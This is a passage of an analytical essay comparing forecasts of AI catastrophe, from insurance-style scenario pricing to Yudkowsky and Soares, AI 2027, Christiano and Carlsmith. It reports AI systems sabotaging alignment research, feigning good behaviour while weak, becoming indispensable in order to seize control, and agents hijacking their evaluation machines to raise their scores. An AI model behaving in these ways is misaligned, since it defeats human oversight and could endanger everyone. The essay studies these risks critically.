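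They also objected to forecasting tournaments. A typical question asks whether an event will happen, such as a disease killing more than 100,000 people by a certain date. The answer is yes whether it kills 110,000 or 50 million, so a forecaster can have an excellent score without knowing how bad things could get.

Philip Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers replied in *False dichotomy alert* that they had designed forecasting tournaments to help intelligence analysts judge probabilities, not to map the tail. That purpose required questions that would resolve quickly. They called the two programmes complementary. Superforecasters try to catch real threats while raising few false alarms, whereas Taleb and his colleagues accept many false alarms to avoid missing a threat to the whole system. Tetlock and his co-authors thought it unclear how much training in forecasting improves judgements about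 rare disasters, and how Taleb could justify accepting so many false alarms without tacitly assuming some probability that the disaster is real.

Taleb's objection to yes-or-no questions applies to some AI risks more than others. Extinction has only one size, so a probability describes it fully. Cyberattacks and engineered pandemics vary widely in size, so the probability that AI will contribute to "a major incident" gives little idea of the expected harm.

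### How other fields report a tail

Climate scientists publish a likely range and a tail side by side. In its 2021 assessment the IPCC projected that, with very high emissions, the average sea level would probably rise by between 0.63 and 1.01 metres by 2100. It could not rule out a rise of nearly two metres, because scientists are deeply uncertain about how ice sheets will behave. The assessment treats a rise that large as a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome and describes how it could come about, but gives it no probability. The likely range is enough for a council deciding where to put a car park, but an engineer designing a nuclear power station on the coast needs the tail.

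In the British government's National Risk Register, officials describe a *reasonable worst case* for each danger, which is the worst plausible version after they set aside highly unlikely variants. They place it on a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of impact on the other. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, cite the register as a way to compare dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. Unlike the two-metre rise, the worst case on the grid has a rough probability. But setting aside highly unlikely variants excludes the far end of the tail, where a small chance of extinction would be.

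Touzet and colleagues reviewed five industries that can cause disasters: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five use probabilities to manage most risks and add deterministic guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. Engineers give such a guarantee by showing that a design meets precise safety criteria in a specified accident, however improbable that accident is. Touzet and colleagues want the same for advanced AI but concede that developers cannot yet provide it. Developers train these systems on data instead of designing each part, and nobody fully understands how the resulting systems work. Until that changes, people who want to limit the worst AI risks have to rely on estimates more than nuclear engineers do.

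The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a range of futures without choosing among them. Its experts think that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or stall, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically as AI systems help with AI research. Presenting several paths makes it harder to mistake one for the whole forecast, as readers did with *AI 2027*. But the paths describe how capable AI becomes, not how much harm it causes. Rapid progress could end well, and AI could still help a terrorist even if it never improved again. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, a reader must supply the probability of each path and the chance of disaster if it happens.

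### Writing the disaster first and pricing it afterwards

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose producing those missing figures with a method borrowed from insurance. They argue that the main obstacle to estimating AI catastrophes is that people have not yet imagined many of them, and so cannot give them probabilities. Their precedent is a request from the United States government's terrorism insurance programme, which asked each insurer to estimate its losses from a kind of attack that had never happened. The scenario was a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday, with the wind from the south-west.

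Carpenter and colleagues propose making this a routine for AI. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, such as a terrorist using an AI model to develop a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency combines their estimates with the record of real incidents, publishes the result and starts on the next story. Each round produces risk estimates for an event that nobody had imagined before.

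If a kind of catastrophe happens $\lambda$ times a year on average and causes an average loss of $\xi$, the expected loss is $\lambda\xi$ a year. An analyst who relies only on past events has a probability $\pi$ of noticing the danger, so on average she underestimates the expected loss by $(1-\pi)\lambda\xi$ a year. For example, if an attack that kills a million people happens once in 200 years on average, and she has a one-in-five chance of thinking of it, the true expected loss is 5,000 deaths a year and she misses 4,000 of them on average.

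This result assumes that the underwriters are right. Carpenter and colleagues measure the analyst's error against the underwriters' own estimates, and their basic model assumes that she cannot do better. They accept that if the underwriters are too anxious, someone who ignored the exercise could be more accurate. As a safeguard, they separate writing the stories from estimating their probabilities, so that underwriters who had no part in writing a frightening story can give it a probability near zero.

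The Atlanta precedent is also weaker for probabilities than for losses, because insurers mainly had to estimate how much they would lose if the bomb went off. The chance of that exact bomb going off at that place and time is almost zero. To price the risk, underwriters would have to estimate the probability of the whole family of attacks that the scenario represents. These families must not overlap, or fifty scenarios about nerve agents would count the same danger fifty times.

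Carpenter and colleagues list further limits. The basic model treats disasters as independent, but real ones can cluster or set one another off. A misaligned AI system might choose harmful actions that its overseers have not imagined, so some of the stories may need to stay secret. The model also assumes that the average loss from each kind of catastrophe is finite, which rules out Weitzman's problem. That assumption is harmless for deaths among people now alive, but substantial if the losses include everything humanity might ever have achieved.

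### How much extinction risk growth could justify

A decision based only on expected loss ignores that AI may also make people much richer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how large a chance of extinction a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would accept in exchange for faster growth.

They first break the probability of doom into four parts. Let $p_1$ be the chance that AI arrives that can do every economically valuable task better than people, $p_2$ the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions, and $p_3$ the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare. Even an AI with good goals could go wrong later if people could not correct it, and $p_4$ is the chance that they cannot. Then

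$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4.$$

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is 19%. If AI of this kind is certain to arrive but the other three are 30%, 30% and 50%, the total is 20%. The totals are nearly equal, but the two sets of beliefs call for different safeguards. The economists chose these values as illustrations and warn against attributing them to anyone.

In the main calculation, the economy grows by 1.75% a year if people keep control and by 30% a year under a well-behaved AI. If the AI is misaligned, everyone dies at once and welfare is zero. Welfare in later years counts for 3% less with each year of delay. The planner compares $W_0$, the total welfare without an AI takeover, with $W_A$, the welfare if a takeover goes well, and accepts any immediate extinction risk below

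$$p^* = 1 - \frac{W_0}{W_A}.$$

The answer depends enormously on risk aversion, which Growiec and Prettner write as $\theta$ and which plays the same part as Weitzman's $\eta$.

| Risk aversion $\theta$ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (their baseline) | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 0.001% |

When $\theta$ is above 1, welfare has an upper limit, so additional consumption eventually adds almost nothing, while extinction eliminates all welfare. When $\theta$ is 1, there is no limit, so a big enough boom can compensate for a large chance of death. One passage of the paper gives the baseline figure as 0.0028%, but its table and discussion both give 0.28%, which matches the formula.

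The thresholds also depend on the assumed level of consumption at which being alive is worth no more than being dead. Setting today's consumption at about 47,000 times that level reproduces the published figures. At $\theta = 1.5$, people would then already enjoy more than 99% of the greatest possible welfare, so growth could add almost nothing. If today's consumption is instead 100 times that level, with everything else unchanged, the baseline threshold rises from 0.28% to about 6%. Both figures are far below the 45% that the planner accepts with $\theta = 1$, but a 3% risk of extinction is unacceptable under the first and acceptable under the second.

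Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with $\theta = 1$, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because consumption grows by 30% a year and about seven years of growth make up for it. The calculation also assumes that money can buy complete safety. It supports spending much more than the world does now, but it does not show how much, because that depends on how much risk each extra pound removes.

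The planner is also hypothetical. Growiec and Prettner expect that in practice a few political leaders and company executives will decide whether to deploy such a system, and they suspect these people are far less averse to risk than the public. If so, these leaders and executives may use something closer to the first row of the table, while everyone else would prefer the second.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

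If improbable disasters count in proportion to their size, anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster seems able to dictate policy. Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), using a name coined by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something far more valuable. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the promised reward until it outweighs Pascal's doubt. Because Pascal maximises expected value, he hands over the wallet. Philosophers call a decision rule *fanatical* if any chance of a prize, however small, beats a modest certain gain once the prize is large enough.

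Growiec and Prettner's model gives fanatical results in both directions when welfare has no ceiling. With $\theta = 0.7$ and growth of 30%, the value of a successful takeover is infinite, so the planner builds the AI even if extinction is 99.9% likely. When she gives nearly as much weight to the distant future as to the present, the value of surviving without a takeover is also infinite. She then refuses any AI that is certain to end humanity eventually, even if that is a million years away. Evidence about the size of the risk doesn't change her decision in either case.

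Many people who worry about AI answer that its risks are not tiny. If the chance of catastrophe is 2%, or even 0.1%, guarding against it is no more fanatical than buying insurance or wearing a seat belt. This is a good answer for anyone who accepts such estimates, but it won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not accept them.

A limit on the loss is more useful because it doesn't require agreement about the probability. If the loss is the deaths of people now alive, it cannot exceed 8.3 billion, and a one-in-100-billion chance of extinction amounts to less than a tenth of one expected death. The mugger can no longer win by naming a bigger number. But the limit makes extinction no worse than the deaths of everyone alive, so people who also value future generations will reject it. If they include a future of unlimited size, the problem returns.

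Another response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, say one in a million. People treat most dangers in daily life this way, but the result, like the mode, depends on how finely they divide the possibilities. A one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe could consist of 10,000 routes, each with a chance of one in ten million, and a person who ignored every route would ignore the whole risk. The threshold makes sense only for the total risk, so somebody has to estimate that. *Dark Speculation* has the same problem, because its stories describe routes one at a time.

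People who accept expected loss do not have to base policy on the worst scenario alone. Carpenter and colleagues warn against adopting the most restrictive policy just because someone has imagined the end of the world. They argue that anyone who writes such a scenario should also consider humanity's likely best response to it. Restricting AI also carries tail risks. Halting it could deny people a vaccine against a future plague, while continuing could give someone the means to create a plague. Growiec and Prettner expect the danger from misaligned AI to be several orders of magnitude greater than the other extinction risks it could reduce. Their estimate is also a judgement about events with no precedent, but it covers the risks on both sides of the choice.

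## The case that catastrophe is the likely outcome

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that extinction is the expected result if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. The case for forecasting the tail, by contrast, treats extinction as improbable but bad enough to matter. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and Soares is its president. They want governments to stop attempts to build superintelligence everywhere.

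### The argument in five steps

1. Developers grow AI systems and do not design them. Engineers write the program that does the training, but they do not write the behaviour that comes out of it. A language model starts as billions of random numbers. The training program has the model guess the next word of a text, calculates how a small change to each number would have improved the guess, makes the changes and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Nobody chooses the final numbers, and nobody can yet read them well enough to explain why a model gave a particular answer. In *Resources for Chapter 2*, an online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that such systems violate many assumptions people make about human inventions.

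2. Training does not fix what a system ends up wanting. Here "wanting" an outcome means reliably steering towards it, as a chess program steers towards keeping its queen. Training strengthens whatever produced good results during training, and many different goals can produce the same results there. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar helped when sugar meant scarce energy. People now enjoy sucralose, which is sweet but gives them almost no energy, and they use contraception. The mismatch only appeared once people had new options. By the same reasoning, an AI that behaves well in training could turn out to have "weird, strange, alien preferences" once it is powerful enough to act on them.

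3. Most such wants leave no room for people. The AI need not hate anyone. Almost any goal that a system pursues on a large scale is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computers, and people use all of these. People might also switch the system off or build a rival. A world full of free and healthy humans is a very specific outcome, and few goals require it.

4. A superintelligence would win a conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the contest to be as one-sided as a match between a modern chess program and the best human player. A system connected to the internet could earn money, hire or deceive people and break into computers long before it had any machinery of its own.

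5. Nobody can repeat the first serious failure. Engineers usually learn to make things safe by watching them break. AI developers can study weaker systems, but the first AI able to defeat humanity is also the first real test of whether their methods work on such an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach to repair after launch. If the methods fail, nobody is left to apply the lesson.

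The conclusion is conditional. Aaron Scher of MIRI also stated it conditionally on TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a Washington state public television programme, saying that a superintelligence built with current methods and understanding "would go catastrophically wrong". Someone could accept all five steps and still expect humanity to survive because they think governments will stop development in time.

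### Foreseeing the end without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares think they can predict the result of building superintelligence, though not when it will arrive, which company will build it or how it would kill people. The introduction to their book, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", is named for this distinction. Nobody can predict where each molecule will go when an ice cube falls into hot water, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. Similarly, a beginner can't predict a strong chess program's moves, or she would play as well as it does, but she can predict that she will lose. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes their easy call about AI as the claim that, by default, people lose control of any superhuman AI they build.

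The phrase "tail risk" therefore does not fit their view, in which survival would require an unusual run of events. When Yudkowsky first met a New York Times reporter, he put the chance that AI would kill him at 99.5%.

It also explains why they give little weight to objections to particular disaster stories. Their book tells one, about a fictional AI called Sable that escapes from the company that made it, but only as an illustration. A large risk can consist of many small ones, so a list of stories may miss most of it. If extinction could come about in 1,000 distinct ways, each with a probability of 0.05%, the total would be 50%, but the ten most vivid ways would cover only 0.5%. A story that always follows the most likely event can also mislead. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any given month, most likely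 nothing extraordinary happens, so the story would contain no surprises, but over three years the chance of at least one is about two in three.

The arithmetic gives no reason to think that the unlisted routes are likely. Any such reason has to come from knowledge of the endpoint. We have that knowledge for ice from physics and long experience, and for chess programs from a record of thousands of games. Nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with a civilisation, so the case for catastrophe rests on the five steps alone.

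Someone who can predict an outcome can usually also predict something that will happen before it. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth can say where telescopes will find it next week. So it is fair to ask Yudkowsky and Soares what people should expect to see before a catastrophe, and what would count against their theory. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that aims to automate work and do not share their fear, complain that the book offers little evidence for the claim in its title. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a grown system with unintended goals should show some strange behaviour early, as chatbots have. But they also expect a capable system to behave well while it is weak, so good behaviour barely counts against their theory, which makes the theory hard to test before a catastrophe.

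### A dated scenario with two endings

*AI 2027* makes far more specific predictions, with dates and figures that anyone can check. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In Alexander's summary, *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research itself, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

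The story's leading company is a fictional American firm, OpenBrain. China steals its best model, which leaves the two countries only months apart. OpenBrain's staff then see signs that their newest system is misaligned and may be sabotaging research meant to correct it. An employee leaks the warnings to the press, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down, which is where the story splits.

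In the "race" ending, they carry on, and the misaligned system designs its successor to serve its own goals. Companies and the government rely on it more and more because its advice is so good. The United States and China agree to hand power to a shared AI, without knowing that the AI systems on both sides are misaligned. Robots build factories that build more robots, and in 2030, when the AI no longer needs human workers, it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. Lifland puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, so the existential catastrophe comes more than two years before the mass death, and people live through apparent prosperity in between.

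In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain spends a few months moving to a safer method, and its next AI turns out to be aligned. The Chinese AI is still misaligned, and the two countries strike a similar deal. People survive, though Lifland concedes that a small group might end up with enormous power.

Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that the scenario was one of many possible futures but "the one that seems most likely to us". The team thinks the race ending is more likely than the slowdown ending, which Lifland says needs luck in several places. He and his colleagues tried to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took longer than two or three months, but they could not find realistic political conditions for it. They kept the slowdown ending partly because a single ending would have made them look more certain than they were. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response on MIRI's site,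 calls the race ending the only realistic path presented and the slowdown full of "wildly optimistic miracles".

Kokotajlo and Alexander, two of the scenario's authors, have given very different probabilities of doom. In 2024 Kokotajlo told the New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. Alexander wrote on his blog in 2023 that his estimate varied but was probably about 33%, so he thought survival more likely than not. Both estimates predate the scenario, and Kokotajlo's includes catastrophic harms other than death.

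Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, once it was in control, at under 50%, and he says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. If a forecaster gives a takeover by misaligned AI a 60% chance, and extinction a 45% chance after a takeover, her probability of extinction by this route is 27%. Permanent disempowerment is then her central scenario, but extinction is not. The race ending describes loss of control, which Lifland and his co-authors thought likely, followed by extinction, which is one of two ways it might finish.

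Other details are even less likely. The team had to choose a specific goal for the misaligned AI, and Lifland recalls giving the one they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. On large questions, such as whether AI would be misaligned, they tried to pick the most likely answer.

In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what governments ought to do. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the scenario recommends a deal among the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Because it is a plan, its 2040 date is not the group's forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

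### How far events have kept pace

Kokotajlo and Lifland have graded *AI 2027* twice. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), they estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted and judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
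| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They also found that AI had sped up AI research less than they had predicted, mainly because they had overestimated the initial speed-up. At 65% of the predicted pace, the move from automated programming to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they changed that to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

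In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the grade to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the increase may come from the choice of questions, since they dropped the computing predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench forecast, one of their clearest misses. They thought their account of early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well but the next part had not. In that part, China's government merges the country's AI projects and pours resources into them, which had not happened as far as they could tell. They also doubted that the leading American companies had reached the level of security the scenario gave OpenBrain.

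The August update also dates the next milestone, the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Let $u$ be the factor by which AI speeds up programming today, $U$ the factor at the milestone and $d$ the number of months in which $u-1$ doubles. The time left is

$$t = d \log_2 \frac{U-1}{u-1}.$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are $u = 2$, $U = 20$ and $d = 5$, which give 21 months from August 2026, or about May 2028. The date depends heavily on $u$, which nobody has measured well. An internal survey at Anthropic gave a speed-up of 4, and the update derives a doubling time of 3.5 months from such surveys. Those values give about May 2027. If the speed-up is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the formula gives spring 2030.

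Kokotajlo is encouraged that two other methods, based on revenue and on the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, gave him almost the same date. But he chose the inputs to all three methods himself, and the update admits that the team may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he told a subcommittee on 30 September that he saw about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028.

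These dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, without any delays that governments might impose. The team had previously been unclear about this.

The grades are the most useful evidence that any detailed scenario of AI catastrophe has produced, but they cover only the early part of the scenario. Revenue, test scores and programming speed are evidence about how soon very capable AI might arrive, not about whether it would be misaligned, take over or kill people. The graded prediction closest to that question was that AI systems in 2025 would no longer produce unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed a possible counterexample, in which a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI called itself "MechaHitler", but they were unsure whether it counted because users had partly provoked it.

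### Where each step is weakest

People who fear AI disagree about this argument. Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten contrasts MIRI with "incrementalists", who think a moderate message keeps governments and companies willing to listen. Both camps are sincere, and the incrementalists have raised the sharpest objections to the argument.

Few critics dispute that developers grow AI systems rather than design them in detail. But this shows only that developers don't understand how the systems work, which doesn't make the systems dangerous. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

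The claim about training is easier to dispute. The philosopher William MacAskill, who has long worked on existential risk, objected in a short review that evolution is a poor model for AI training. Developers can watch how a system behaves, change its training and test it in new situations, none of which evolution could do on purpose. Current systems learn from human writing and mostly do what people ask. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that they predict good behaviour during training, and that people's tastes also fitted their environment until it changed. *AI 2027* raises the same doubt about its fictional models, whose apparent honesty might be a real commitment or just a way to get good ratings. The evolutionary example shows that training can fail to instil the intended goal, but not that the resulting goals will be nearly unrelated to it. People who use contraception, for instance,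 often still want children and love them. The argument's weakest point is the step from imperfect goals to the completely alien ones it requires.

The claim that there will be only one try depends on speed. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sudden leap in ability without adequately defending it. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from the failures of each system before building a slightly stronger one. Lawfare's review also treats what happens before the first superhuman AI as an open question. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that, however small the steps, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and methods tested on weaker systems may fail on it. The first flight of a new aircraft carries a similar risk, but most succeed because the ground tests were close enough to real flight. The risk therefore depends on how much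 the first dangerous system differs from the last one that could be tested safely. Lifland's median for the time from automated coder to superintelligence is two years, but he gives roughly a one-in-five chance to ten years or more. He finds those slower cases less pressing because people would have time to respond. That time would help only if people used it, and in the race ending of *AI 2027* the committee sees the warnings and votes to continue.

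The prediction that a superintelligence would win rests on a comparison with a game in which both sides start with equal forces and follow fixed rules. A real AI would start without factories or soldiers, and people could cut its power. The race ending shows how it might avoid an open fight by staying inside its company and becoming indispensable. Lifland thinks this would work better than escaping, since an escaped system would have far fewer computers and might alert everyone. But the plan depends on people handing over control, and it is easier if one company is well ahead. By the team's own grading, the leading American companies have been within two months of one another. Lifland is unsure whether rival systems would be more likely to help watch for a rogue one or to be misaligned too and cooperate with it.

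The final objection accepts that AI might take over but denies that everyone would die. MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares move too quickly from imperfect alignment to an AI that wants people gone. Lifland argues that sparing humanity would take a tiny share of the resources available to an AI in space, so even a very slight concern for people might be enough to save them. Yudkowsky had already argued in a 2024 LessWrong essay that the small size of the sacrifice would not by itself lead an AI to spare people. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and its owner does not give $77 to every stranger who asks. Slight concern could still matter, though, since rich people do give to causes they care about even slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that slight concern would protect people as they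 are, since an AI might change them into something it liked better, much as people turned wolves into dogs. The dispute again depends on how alien an AI's goals turn out to be, including whether any concern for people survives training.

If Lifland is right, "everyone dies" overstates the likely result, but people would live on without any say in their future. Some of the most alarmed insiders now also describe loss of control, rather than extinction, as the likely outcome. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, testified to New York City Council the following month. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that Coxon called it "more likely than not" that humanity loses control to AI on the current path, and said only that extinction could follow.

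## The case that survival is likely and the danger still large

Several researchers better known than Coxon share his fears but put the probability of catastrophe between 5% and 50%. They think people will probably survive, but they don't consider the danger remote.

### What each estimate covers

Evan Hubinger's estimate is the most precise because it includes both an event, extinction, and a deadline, 2036. But the ">10%" in his September 2026 post, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, is only a lower bound, consistent with an estimate of 11% or of 60%. Someone who put the risk at 60% would probably have chosen a higher bound, so Hubinger probably expects survival, but we can't be sure from the post.

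His other statements fit this reading. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he added that current models pose a low risk and that he worries about superintelligence arising from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Ten months earlier, Hubinger (2025) had called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, and he wrote in his September post that Anthropic has no plan for aligning one.

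The ten-year limit matters because a 10% chance of extinction in every decade would compound to 41% after five decades and 52% after seven. A forecaster with that view would expect humanity to survive until 2036 and to be extinct by 2096. Hubinger is worried about a single transition, so the risk he describes probably doesn't repeat every decade.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave CNN a probability of between 10% and 20% in August 2026. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, doesn't specify what event or period this range covers, but does report Hinton's remark that anyone who gives such figures is making "a wild guess". According to *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian news report by Antena 3, Hinton also considers someone else's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade reasonable.

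Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave his often-quoted figure of 25% at an Axios event in September 2025 as the chance that things go very badly. Scribner gives his range as 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome". Both phrases cover more than extinction. A dictatorship that used AI to stay in power permanently could count as things going very badly, even if most people lived. Lists that put Amodei's 25% next to Hubinger's 10% make Amodei look more pessimistic, but he may not be.

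Paul Christiano separates the events himself. In 2023 he gave 20% and 46% as his best guesses, which break down as follows.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over and most people die | 11% |
| AI systems take over and most people live | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
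| None of these | 54% |

His 2023 forecast implies an 80% chance that most people stay alive, but only a 54% chance that they do so with their future intact. Both outcomes were therefore more likely than not, the second only narrowly. He also warned that he might answer such a question with 33% one day and 66% the next. A swing that large could have moved his estimate of a good future from above 50% to below it.

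### Christiano in 2026

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind OpenAI, in September 2026. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* quotes Christiano as seeing "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He gave no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presents this as support for a warning about extinction, but Christiano was writing mainly about control. Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people* quotes the rest of his argument. If developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects "we will permanently lose control of it", and most people could then die.

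That conditional forecast is close to MIRI's view of superintelligence built with current methods. But Christiano gives humanity a better chance than MIRI does of slowing down or improving its methods first, and he is less sure that loss of control would kill everyone.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He would put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped the real probability was much lower, because he did not expect them to take the very fastest route, but he thought it would remain "exceptionally high" under realistic policies. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying the risk over the next twelve months alone was "more like a 10%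 risk than a 1% risk".

The 50% estimate is similar to one he gave in 2023, when he put the chance of takeover at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it and 22% with realistic efforts. The two conditions differ a little, but his view of how dangerous careless development would be has barely changed. He does now expect much faster progress. He told Patel that expecting slower progress had been his most obvious mistake, and he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

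Christiano also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason that most of them would die. Antena 3 reported this as a warning that many people would most likely die in an AI accident in the near future, which is a stronger claim. Suppose a listener has a 30% chance of dying because of AI, 25% of heart disease, 20% of cancer and 25% of other causes. AI is then her most likely cause of death, but there is a 70% chance that she will die of something else. The ranking also depends on how the causes are grouped. If heart disease and cancer were counted together as "illness", illness would come first at 45%.

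### Why they don't call it a tail

These forecasters' central scenario is closer to a huge upheaval that people survive, as in the second row of the invented table in the first section, than to the spread of electricity. Christiano sees very little chance that the transition to superintelligence would look smooth, even if people keep control of it. The central scenario also assumes that people have acted to prevent the worst.

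Amodei makes this last point most directly. When CNN asked him in September 2026 for a probability, he replied that a fixed figure makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice". International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports his answer, that the chance of disaster is very low on the right path and could be higher than Hubinger's figure on the wrong one. Let $w$ be the probability that humanity takes the right path, and let $p_r$ and $p_w$ be the risks on the right and wrong paths. The overall risk is

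$$p = w\,p_r + (1-w)\,p_w.$$

For example, a forecaster who gives even odds to the two paths, with a 2% risk on one and 40% on the other, has an overall risk of 21%. That figure accurately summarizes her beliefs, but it leaves out the 38-percentage-point difference between the paths, which is the part people can do something about. Amodei is right that a single number conceals this. He still has to hold some view about $w$, because he runs a company that builds these systems and the case for building them depends on $w$.

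Christiano agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that no model or reference class can establish whether the probability of takeover is 10% or 50%. He still concludes that governments and companies should act at once. Ignorance alone doesn't support that conclusion, because without a model the risk could equally be 0.01%. He relies instead on evidence, particularly what AI systems have started to do.

Christiano's main example is the attack on Hugging Face. In his account, agents that wanted a high score took control of the computers that ran their evaluation, and the attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or aim at complete control. Zvi, who shares most of Christiano's worries, thinks many listeners will doubt that such an incident would escalate. He lists several ways it might stop. For instance, the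 system could get its reward and lose interest in further control, or people could notice while they were still able to reverse the damage. The attack is good evidence that agents will break rules and systems to get a score, but much weaker evidence about whether they would treat people as obstacles or seek complete control, and most of the harm depends on those two steps.

### Carlsmith's six steps

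None of these four forecasters has shown how he calculated his figure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith showed his calculation in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
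|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| A version that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than an attractive version that does | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems seek power and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
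| Their power grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the other 95% on outcomes without an existential catastrophe. The most probable, at 35%, was that nobody would be able to build such systems affordably by 2070. Next, at 31%, was that people would build them and aligned systems would not be much harder to build than misaligned ones. He gave another 8% to AI systems doing more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage before people regained control. He therefore thought people were more likely to survive and act on a severe warning than to suffer an existential catastrophe.

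In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to above 10%, without publishing new figures for each step. Anyone who now treats the first two steps as certain gets 9.9% from his earlier figures for the other four. Faster progress in AI could therefore account for nearly all of the increase, even if he had not changed his mind about alignment.

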